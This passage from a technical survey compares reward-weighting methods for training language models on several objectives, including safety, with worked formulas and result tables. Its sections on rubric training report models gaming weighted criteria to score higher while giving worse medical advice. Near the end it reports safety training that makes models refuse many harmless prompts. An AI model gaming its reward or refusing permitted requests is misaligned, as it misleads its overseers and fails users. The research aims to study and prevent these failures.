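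The coefficient is also much higher for a rare success than for a rare failure, as in the earlier comparison of recording violations and recording compliance. Giving rare successes more weight makes sense if a single success shows the model something new, but a judge that passed one response by mistake would raise the weight just as much.

SAW's gains are small. On tool use, it raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points across two models and both versions of the method. On summaries of forum posts, the total score rose from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20 with GRPO and from 18.8 to 19.1 with GDPO. The researchers averaged four evaluations of each trained model but don't report repeated training runs, so some of these gains could be chance.

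SAW's main advantage over more elaborate methods is that it adds little training time. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) also changes the weights during training, and one of its two methods computes a separate gradient for each reward. In SAW's tests, that method more than doubled the time per training step, while SAW added less than 3%. SAW's overall scores were also slightly higher.

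### Conflicting results

Jiang and colleagues compared several methods on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes). The table gives averages over five benchmarks for the model with four billion parameters:

| Training | Correct answers (%) | Within the length limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 90.4 |
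| GRPO, correctness only | 39.9 | 77.8 |
| GRPO, weighted sum | 39.0 | 96.4 |
| Standardized rewards | 38.8 | 96.2 |
| GDPO | 13.4 | 97.8 |
| DVAO | 42.2 | 99.9 |

Training with GDPO gave much worse results than no training at all, which conflicts with its developers' results. Their training also rewarded correctness and staying within 4,000 tokens, and their smallest model scored 6.3 points higher on a set of competition problems with GDPO than with GRPO.

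The fourth row suggests that standardizing each reward is not the cause, because GDPO without the final standardization over the batch scored almost the same as the plain sum. The final step can make training less stable, because it divides by a standard deviation that shrinks as more groups have tied rewards. With a single reward, if only 8 of 128 groups contain any difference in reward, this step multiplies their advantages by four. But Liu, Dong and colleagues found the opposite in their tests, where training sometimes failed without this step. The cause could also be a faulty implementation or an unlucky run.

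DVAO and the weighted sum give proportional advantages within each group, so DVAO's lead of 3.2 points can't come from a better balance between correctness and length within a group. It could come from smaller updates on prompts where the two rewards conflict, or from chance, since Jiang and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, compared the methods again with two or three training runs each. They used a different model with seven billion parameters that already reasoned at length, and averaged over four mathematics benchmarks:

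| Training | Correct answers (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 42.6 | 487 |
| DVAO | 40.0 | 508 |
| SAW | 47.4 | 855 |
| SA-MRPO | 49.9 | 856 |

This time GDPO did better than DVAO. (GRPO scored 33.2%, but its reward had extra terms, so the comparison isn't fair.) The last row is their own method, which weights each standardized reward by

$$w_k (1 - s_k)^{\gamma}$$

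where $s_k$ is the average reward as a fraction of its possible range and $\gamma$ controls the strength of the adjustment. With their setting of 0.75, a reward averaging 0.9 gets a factor of 0.18 and one averaging 0.3 gets 0.77. Unlike SAW's weights, these don't depend on where the scale starts, as long as the developer states the limits of the scale.

The two methods with the most correct answers also allowed much longer responses, trading some of the length reward for correctness. A developer who cares mainly about correctness should prefer them, but one who pays for every token might not. The comparison therefore only partly shows which formula trains better, because it also reflects the trade-off each one makes between correctness and length.

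### What happens when a reward is noisy

Wang and colleagues also corrupted the length reward by setting it to zero for a random 30% of responses. Training normally raised the share of correct answers by about 10 to 12 percentage points. The corruption reduced this gain by 10.2 points for DVAO, 5.9 for GDPO, 2.3 for SAW and 2.1 to 2.7 for SA-MRPO. These are single runs, but DVAO's loss is large enough to cancel nearly all the benefit of training. With 10% corruption, no method lost more than 0.4 points.

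A rough calculation may explain why SAW did better. Suppose 30% of answers are correct and every response is within the length limit, so that the corrupted length reward is 1 for 70% of responses and 0 for the rest. Both rewards then have a standard deviation of 0.46, so DVAO gives them equal influence, as GDPO would whatever their standard deviations, and half of the influence goes to random numbers. The coefficient of variation is 1.53 for correctness and 0.65 for length, so SAW gives the random numbers only 30% of the influence.

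SAW succeeds here because the averages differ. If the model had rarely earned the corrupted reward, that reward's low average would have increased its weight. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that DVAO may give too much weight to a reward whose variance comes from noise. The identity shows that a plain weighted sum has the same weakness.

### Experiments with safety rewards

None of the experiments with GDPO, DVAO or SAW described so far used a safety reward. Their rewards covered correctness, format, length, program errors and the quality of summaries, and a program could check most of them exactly. Safety scores usually come from a judge or a reward model, which makes noise a bigger problem.

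Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, trained models on helpfulness and safety and report better results than with GRPO or GDPO. Their method computes GDPO's standardized rewards and then discards responses on which the rewards disagree. A strict version discards any response that is above average on one reward and below average on another. A milder version keeps a response if

$$\frac{\left|\sum_k w_k A_k\right|}{\sum_k \left|w_k A_k\right|}$$

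exceeds a threshold, where $A_k$ is the response's standardized score on reward $k$. A response with 1.2 for safety and −0.8 for helpfulness has a value of 0.2 with equal weights.

On risky prompts, the strict version would often discard both refusals and harmful answers, because a refusal is usually safer but less helpful than the rest of its group, and a harmful answer is usually more helpful but less safe. If the group contains nothing else, the model learns nothing from it, even though most developers would clearly prefer the refusal.

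*ORPG* (2026) also trains on helpfulness and harmlessness. It calibrates the scores with fixed statistics from held-out data, subtracts each group's average and puts both rewards on a shared scale. This makes the units comparable without giving a reward whose scores are nearly tied the same influence as one whose scores differ widely.

A third study uses the variance of safety scores to decide which parts of a conversation matter most. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, have a model produce eight versions of a conversation and compute, for each turn $t$,

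$$U_t = \mathrm{Var}_t \cdot e^{-\bar r_t}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_t$ is the variance of the safety scores and $\bar r_t$ is their average. Turns with a higher $U_t$ get more weight in the reward. The idea is that mixed scores reveal a situation in which the model has not settled on safe behaviour.

A low variance can also mean that the model is unsafe every time. The exponential term doesn't deal with this case, because $U_t$ is zero whenever the variance is zero, although Zhu, Chen and colleagues recognize the problem and write that the term deals with it. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a conversation has three turns, one always safe, one always unsafe and one safe half of the time. Their formula gives the always-safe and always-unsafe turns the same weight, 0.32, and the third turn 0.37. The trained models did become safer, with attacks succeeding over 10% less often, but the training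 also included examples of refusals, so the turn weights may not explain much of the improvement.

### Low variance as noise and high entropy as noise

*DVAO* and *SAW* associate noise with low variance, while ENCORE associates it with high entropy. Both assumptions can be right because the methods compare different things.

During training, the judge usually stays the same while the model improves. As the responses become more alike, scoring error makes up more of the variance, just as it does when a developer removes the worst responses from a batch. Once the model has nearly mastered a rule, low variance therefore suggests that most of the remaining differences in scores are errors, as *SAW* describes. In its tool-use experiment, the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 training steps, while the format reward was still rising.

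ENCORE compares different rules on a fixed set of responses. If the rules differ mainly in their scoring errors, extra spread in a rule's scores is a sign of noise. That condition is most plausible before training, when the developer is choosing between rules that vary in how hard they are to judge.

Scores can have low variance during training without being noisy. Early on, nearly every response may fail a difficult test, and the few that pass are the ones the model needs to learn from. A program that checks the length or format of a response makes no scoring errors, so low variance in *DVAO*'s experiments could not have meant noisy scoring.

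The next table shows how a pass-or-fail rule's influence changes under each formula as a model learns the rule. Influence here is the rule's weight times the spread of its scores, before rescaling, with the whole batch treated as one group. Only the changes within a column are meaningful. ENCORE normally keeps its weights fixed, so its column assumes that the developer recomputes them at each stage.

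| Responses that pass | Plain sum or DVAO | GDPO | SAW | SA-MRPO | ENCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 1 | 9.95 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

With a plain sum, a rule has the most influence when half of the responses pass. SAW and SA-MRPO move influence towards rules that the model rarely follows. As a rule's pass rate rises from 50% to 99%, its nominal weight in ENCORE rises by 38% before rescaling, because the verdicts become more uniform. The rule still loses influence as the spread of its scores falls. None of the formulas accounts for whether a verdict is correct.

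### Why fixed weights become outdated

Razin and colleagues prove that the same reward model can have a high variance for one language model and a low variance for another. Training gradually changes the language model, so any weight based on spread can become outdated. ENCORE's weights are especially at risk because they come from existing collections of responses rather than from the model being trained.

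Suppose privacy is scored pass or fail and has the same nominal weight as helpfulness, whose scores have a constant standard deviation of 0.3. If the share of responses that protect privacy rises from 60% to 99%, the standard deviation of the privacy scores falls from 0.49 to 0.10. Privacy's share of the influence then drops from 62% to 25%, although the weights haven't changed.

Changing a weight may also have less effect than a developer expects. When Liu, Dong and colleagues reduced the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, the share of overlong responses hardly changed. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Keeping a response short is much easier than solving a competition problem, so the model learned to do it even when the reward was small. The researchers suggest giving the easier reward only when the harder one is satisfied.

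Only part of a weight should change during training. If a developer considers one violent response as bad as 20 privacy leaks, that judgement still holds after the model has learned to avoid most leaks. The reliability of the scores does change, so the developer can keep the value of each objective fixed and update the reliability estimates by regularly re-rating a sample of the model's current responses.

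Updating the weights too often has risks. Jiang and colleagues warn that standard deviations from groups of four or fewer responses may be too noisy to use, and suggest averaging them over several batches. If the weights change at every step, a rise in the total reward may come from the new weights instead of better responses, so the developer should track each objective separately. A formula that lowers the weight of whatever the model has mastered will also lower the weight of mastered safety rules, which may still be essential.

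## Protecting against rare and severe harms

Suppose a model gives working instructions for a weapon in one response out of 1,000. If a developer considers each such response 10,000 times as bad as a minor fault, their expected harm is ten times that of a minor fault in every response. But scores on a rule against giving such instructions hardly vary, so a weight based on their spread can't reflect the harm. The developer has to protect the rule in some other way, and every alternative has drawbacks.

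### One violation in 1,000 responses

If one response in 1,000 breaks a rule, a group of eight contains no violation with probability $0.999^8$, or 0.992. All eight then get the same score on the rule, so only about one group in 125 has differing scores to learn from. In the other 124, DVAO, the method of Jiang and colleagues, gives the rule zero weight, and GDPO gives every response a standardized score of zero on it.

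When a violation does occur, GRPO limits how much it can affect training. In a group of eight, no advantage can be lower than $-\sqrt{7}$, or about −2.65. Once a penalty is large enough to put the violating response far below the other seven, making the penalty a thousand times larger barely lowers that response's advantage.

ENCORE gives the weapons rule a high weight because its rating entropy is only 0.008, which makes the factor $e^{-H/2}$ 0.996, close to the maximum of 1. But a rule against ending a response in mid-sentence would get the same weight if models broke it equally rarely. The weight is also too low to protect against the harm. If the other nine rules are pass-or-fail and half of the responses pass each one, the weapons rule gets a weight of 0.135 and each of the others gets 0.096. A response that breaks the weapons rule then scores higher than one that follows it if it passes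 two more of the other rules.

### How a learned rule can lose its protection

Some training methods reduce a rule's weight as the model learns to follow it. In Wang and colleagues' SA-MRPO, the factor $(1-s)^\gamma$ shrinks as the average score $s$ approaches 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.75, a safety rule that 99.9% of responses pass gets a factor of 0.0056, while helpfulness with an average score of 0.5 gets 0.59.

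Now suppose that one response in a group of eight breaks the rule and is also one standard deviation more helpful than the group's average. With equal starting weights, its advantage before the final standardization is

$$0.59 \times 1 - 0.0056 \times 2.65 = 0.58$$

so training makes the violating response more likely. Without the adjustment, the advantage would be 1 − 2.65, or −1.65, and training would make the response less likely.

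Wang and colleagues derive the exponent at which the sign changes:

$$\gamma^* = \frac{\ln \chi}{\ln(b_2/b_1)}$$

Here $\chi$ is the ratio of the two contributions before the adjustment, 2.65 in the example. $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the fractions of each reward that the model has yet to earn, 0.001 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness. The result is 0.16, and every positive exponent in their experiments was at least 0.25.

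The weight recovers if violations become more common, but far too late for a severe harm. With $\gamma$ at 0.75, a lone violation like this one would get a negative advantage only once about 14% of all responses broke the rule.

Rewarding one such response doesn't prove that the model becomes less safe overall. That also depends on whether the changes that improve helpfulness tend to reduce safety. Wang and colleagues show that an update initially works against objective $a$ if

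$$\tilde w_a \lVert g_a \rVert^2 + \sum_{k \neq a} \tilde w_k\, g_a^\top g_k < 0$$

where $\tilde w_k$ is the adjusted weight of objective $k$, and $g_k$ is its gradient, the direction in which changing the model improves that objective fastest. If the safety and helpfulness gradients have equal length, the weights in the example make this happen as soon as the angle between them exceeds about 90.5 degrees. With equal weights, it could not happen at any angle.

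Experiments by Wang and colleagues show a learned objective slipping in this way. As they raised $\gamma$ from 0.25 to 1, the average correctness reward rose from 0.476 to 0.540, while the reward for short responses, which the model had nearly mastered, fell from 0.986 to 0.899. That trade is reasonable for length, but a similar loss on a rule against severe harm would be disastrous. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the method forces the model to keep what it has learned.

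A model can also follow a safety rule less reliably after the developer stops training it on that rule. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) warns that later fine-tuning can weaken safe behaviour even if the new data are harmless, and *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes the same risk when developers train a model to reason better.

### Buying back a violation

Even if the weight stays constant, good scores on other criteria can make up for a violation. Suppose a user describes the symptoms of a heart attack. A response earns 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 1 point for each of ten minor criteria it meets. Response A gives the emergency advice and meets four minor criteria, which earns 9 of 15 points, or 0.60. Response B omits the emergency advice but meets all ten minor criteria, and scores 0.67.

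Training can also favor the minor points, because they are easier to earn. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model meets criterion $i$, the expected reward is $\sum_i w_i p_i / \sum_i w_i$. Raising the probability of a 1-point reminder to rest from 0.5 to 1 adds as much as raising the probability of the emergency advice from 0.5 to 0.6. The reminder may require only a stock sentence, while giving the emergency advice more often requires recognizing more emergencies.

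### Higher scores and worse medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) tested whether training exploits this kind of compensation. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on medical questions. A judge model checked each response against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted sum of the verdicts.

They then measured two things on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria written for each question, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. This table gives the main results for the smaller model, averaged over three training runs:

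| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with shorter responses | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One all-or-nothing group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |

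Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. When the user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model gave an answer of almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Two other judges, which saw the responses but no criteria, preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of comparisons.

The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about the same size as the change from paraphrasing. A developer could run this test before training to find out which shortcuts raise the reward.

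The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, puts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. A group counts only if the response meets every criterion in it:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, $I_k$ is the list of criteria in group $k$, and $W_k$ is their combined weight. In a group of four criteria, if three are each met half of the time, independently, meeting the fourth earns an eighth of the group's weight on average, compared with the full weight if the other three are always met. ProRubric also adds a failure clause to each group, for example that the response must not delay urgent care.

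Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the way of adding up the verdicts was clearly part of the problem, but it doesn't seem to be all of it. The researchers attribute the remaining loss to compensation between groups, but putting all the criteria into one group removes that compensation and gave almost the same appropriateness, 36.9.

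The effect also depends on the subject. Training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The study is also about common omissions, not rare harms. If a rule against severe harm belonged to only one of four equally weighted groups, a response that broke it could still receive three quarters of the reward. To prevent this, the rule would have to apply to every group.

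### Minimum weights

The simplest protection is a minimum weight $m_k$ for each critical rule:

$$w_k' = \max(w_k, m_k)$$

The developer then shrinks the other weights so that all the weights still add up to 1. If all scores run from 0 to 1 and the minimum weight is greater than the combined weight of all the ordinary rules, high scores on those rules cannot make up for failing the rule with the minimum. In the heart attack example, the emergency advice would need more than 10 points. At 11 points, A scores 15/21, or 0.71, and B scores 10/21, or 0.48.

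A priority weight that only multiplies an automatic weight gives less protection. *SAW* lets developers use such multipliers but sets no minimum. If 99.9% of responses comply with a safety rule, its coefficient of variation is 0.03. Helpfulness with a coefficient of 0.5 would then get 16 times the weight, so the developer would need a multiplier of 16 to make the two weights equal. At 99.99% compliance, the multiplier would have to be 50.

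*TherapyGym* (2026), which trains chatbots for therapy, tested fixed penalties for safety violations. The violation rate was 0.43 without a penalty and 0.13 with a penalty of 0.1, but penalties of 0.2 and 1.0 often made training unstable. The researchers attribute this to the total reward becoming negative early on, but that alone shouldn't matter in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. A more likely cause is that the penalty outweighed the differences in therapeutic skill.

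A minimum weight also has no effect in the 124 of the 125 groups that contain no violation. It only ensures that a violation counts when one appears.

### Making one reward depend on another

A developer can also withhold a less important reward until the response meets a more important standard. Liu and colleagues, who developed GDPO, write this as

$$\tilde r_k = r_k \cdot \mathbf{1}[r_l \ge t]$$

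where $r_l$ is the more important reward and $t$ is the threshold. The factor $\mathbf{1}[r_l \ge t]$ is 1 if $r_l$ reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. To protect safety, $r_l$ would be the safety score and $r_k$ helpfulness. With a threshold of 0.8, a harmful answer scoring 0.1 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness gets a total of 0.1 instead of 1.0. A refusal scoring 1.0 and 0.1 gets 1.1, while a safe and useful answer scoring 0.95 and 0.8 gets 1.75. The model therefore still has a reason to be helpful.

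Liu and colleagues tested the idea on mathematics problems, where a response earned the reward for staying within 4,000 tokens only if its answer was correct. The table gives averages over five benchmarks for a model with seven billion parameters:

| Training | Correct answers (%) | Overlong responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, separate rewards | 68.3 | 0.9 |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 68.3 | 10.7 |
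| GDPO, separate rewards | 68.9 | 0.2 |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 70.3 | 4.9 |

The conditional reward reduced the model's emphasis on length, as intended, but this led to more correct answers only with GDPO. The conditional reward also made the weights easier to use, because lowering its weight steadily increased the share of overlong responses, which was not the case for the ordinary length reward. None of these experiments involved safety.

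A threshold of 0.8 treats scores of 0.79 and 0.81 very differently, and if every response in a group fails it, the model gets no guidance on helpfulness. Multiplying the safety and quality scores avoids the sudden jump and still penalizes a very low score. Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same average as two scores of 0.5, but their product is 0.09 instead of 0.25. *SafeCtrl-RL* (2026) uses a weighted product but gives any response with a critical safety violation a reward of zero.

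### Limits instead of weights

In constrained training, the developer sets a limit on harm, and the weight adjusts until the model respects it. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, which it calls the cost. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, describe its goal as the highest average helpfulness $r$ for which the average cost $c$ is no more than $d$. Safe RLHF maximizes the average of

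$$r(x, y) - \lambda\,\big(c(x, y) - d\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, a weight that changes during training. It rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, a scheme that *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adapts to GRPO. A simple version is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat c - d)\big)$$

where $\hat c$ is the measured average cost and $\eta$ is the step size. The weight of a learned safety rule can still fall, as in SA-MRPO, but it keeps rising for as long as violations exceed a limit that somebody chose.

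The violation rate is hard to measure when violations are rare. Suppose the limit is one violation in 10,000 responses and each batch has 2,048 responses. A model exactly at the limit produces no violations in 81% of batches, so $\lambda$ usually falls. When a batch does contain one violation, its measured rate is about five times the limit. The developer has to average over many batches, which delays the response to a real problem.

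Another weakness is that an average allows compensation between responses. If 999 responses have a cost of −0.1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.05, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) therefore constrains the whole distribution:

$$P_\pi(c > t) \le P_{\text{ref}}(c > t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

Under one constraint, the trained model must not exceed any level of harm more often than a reference model does. Compared with limits on average harm, this constraint improved harmlessness with similar helpfulness. But if the reference model gives weapons instructions once in 1,000 responses, the trained model is allowed to do so just as often.

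*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps the limit on the average harm score but makes it stricter during training, then tests the finished model using an upper confidence bound on that average. Such tests need many more responses when harms are rare. To be 95% confident that the violation rate is below one in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 random responses with no violations. For one in 100,000, it takes about 300,000.

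Pandit and colleagues replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit:

$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi) - \lambda \max\{J_C(\pi),\, 0\}$$

Here $J_R$ is the average reward and $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds $d$. They prove that the best solution exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the reward. Because they allow negative rewards, the bound should be twice as high. With rewards between −1 and 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.001, $\lambda$ would have to be at least 2,000. In practice they use a moderate value, to which the guarantee doesn't apply, and their limit also applies to the average cost.

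Standardizing can also weaken a constraint. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark for medical agents, describes a version of constrained GRPO that standardizes each cost within the group before applying the multipliers. If one response in a group violates a constraint and the others all have the same cost, the violation then counts the same whether it is severe or mild.

A developer can also rank the objectives and train in stages. *LexiSafe* (2026) does this in simulated control tasks. It reduces crashes first, then reduces speeding, and only then improves the reward, while keeping crashes, and later speeding, within set limits. The developer therefore doesn't have to find a suitable weight for crashes in each task. The limits are essential because later training could otherwise undo the earlier gains. Lan and colleagues also train on one class of criteria at a time, so that a high score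 for completeness can't offset a low one for accuracy, but their method gives each class no weight while the model trains on another.

### Dependencies between criteria

Sometimes one criterion should count only if the response meets another. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose a method called GEAR, which has a language model draw a graph of such dependencies for each prompt. The credit for criterion $i$ is

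$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big(\hat q_j + (1 - \hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the judge's score for the criterion, and the product covers the criteria $j$ on which it depends. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of the credit that remains if the response fails criterion $j$. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition without which the criterion doesn't apply.

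If the emergency advice is a strong prerequisite for all ten minor criteria, response B keeps only a fifth of its points and scores 0.13, while A still scores 0.60. Without such prerequisites, GEAR is an ordinary weighted sum, so points on minor criteria can still make up for missing emergency advice.

Lv and colleagues compared GEAR with a weighted sum and with hard gating, which uses the same graph but removes all the credit when a prerequisite fails. The scores are averages over medical, writing and legal benchmarks and three training runs:

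| Model | Weighted sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

Rewiring the graph's links at random lowered the score on the medical benchmark to 55.8, slightly below the weighted sum's 56.7, so the choice of links matters. Human checkers judged 91.7% of 180 sampled links to be valid, but they did not look for missing ones. GEAR removes some credit that responses deserve. In 300 cases that people labelled, it kept 65% of the credit for criteria whose prerequisites the response had met, while hard gating kept 23%.

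The same mechanism can weaken a safety penalty. Lv and colleagues give the example of a penalty for omitting a warning, which should apply only if the response gives medical advice. If the judge wrongly puts the probability that it does at 0.1, only a tenth of the penalty remains. A rule against severe harm should therefore not depend on any other criterion, though other criteria can depend on it.

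### Prompts that provoke violations

None of these formulas can use a violation that the model doesn't produce during training. Developers can make violations more common by choosing prompts that tend to provoke them. If the violation rate on such prompts is 20%, 83% of groups of eight contain at least one violation, compared with 0.8% on ordinary prompts. Even if only one prompt in twenty is chosen this way, about 5% of all groups contain a violation, six times as many as with ordinary prompts alone.

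*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) goes further by writing the beginning of the model's reasoning. On harmful prompts, the model has to continue from unsafe reasoning and earns a high reward only if it still responds safely. On harmless prompts, it starts from reasoning that leads to a refusal and has to answer helpfully instead. The paper reports better safety, fewer unnecessary refusals and no loss in mathematical performance.

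The violation rate measured on the selected prompts is far above the one that users experience, and if a developer uses it in a constraint, $\lambda$ will respond to that higher rate. The developer should set a separate limit for these prompts or measure the ordinary rate on a separate sample. Provoking violations also works only for harms that somebody has thought of. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety training methods on a model with seven billion parameters. With either method, the model refused every explicitly harmful request in the test, but it refused less reliably when it had to piece together the harmful aim from a long text.

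### When the judge is wrong

A judge's mistakes can do more damage when the limit is stricter. Suppose a judge catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of safe responses. If one response in 1,000 is a violation, about 98% of the responses it flags are safe. Giving every flagged response a reward of zero would then mostly teach the model to avoid the kinds of safe responses that the judge wrongly flags.

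Pandit and colleagues found examples of such confusion in Safe RLHF's cost model. When a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, the model rated the advice to call a locksmith as unsafe, with a score of 0.80. It also gave 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering dangerous and unethical. The model seems to have given more weight to alarming words than to the meaning of the responses.

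A model that learns from such mistakes may refuse harmless requests. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, the two safety training methods raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 1.6% to 41.2% with one method and 36.4% with the other. The study doesn't trace these refusals to a faulty judge, but it shows how much safety training can increase them.

All-or-nothing rules also compound small errors. If a judge recognizes compliance with each of ten criteria 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a response that meets all ten passes only 60% of the time. This may be why hard gating did worse than a plain weighted sum in Lv and colleagues' experiments. Hard gating can also stall learning. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, putting all the criteria in one group gave every response the same reward in about two thirds of rollout groups.

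Strict limits therefore work better on prompts chosen to provoke violations. If 20% of the responses to these prompts are violations, 83% of the same judge's flags are correct. On ordinary prompts, a developer could require a second judge to confirm each flag before the reward drops to zero. If the second judge were equally accurate and made independent errors, 27% of confirmed flags would be real violations, up from 2% with one judge, and the two judges would still catch 90% of violations. But the errors of Kohli's nine judges were far from independent, and a second judge that is also misled by the word "lock" would confirm the first one's mistake.
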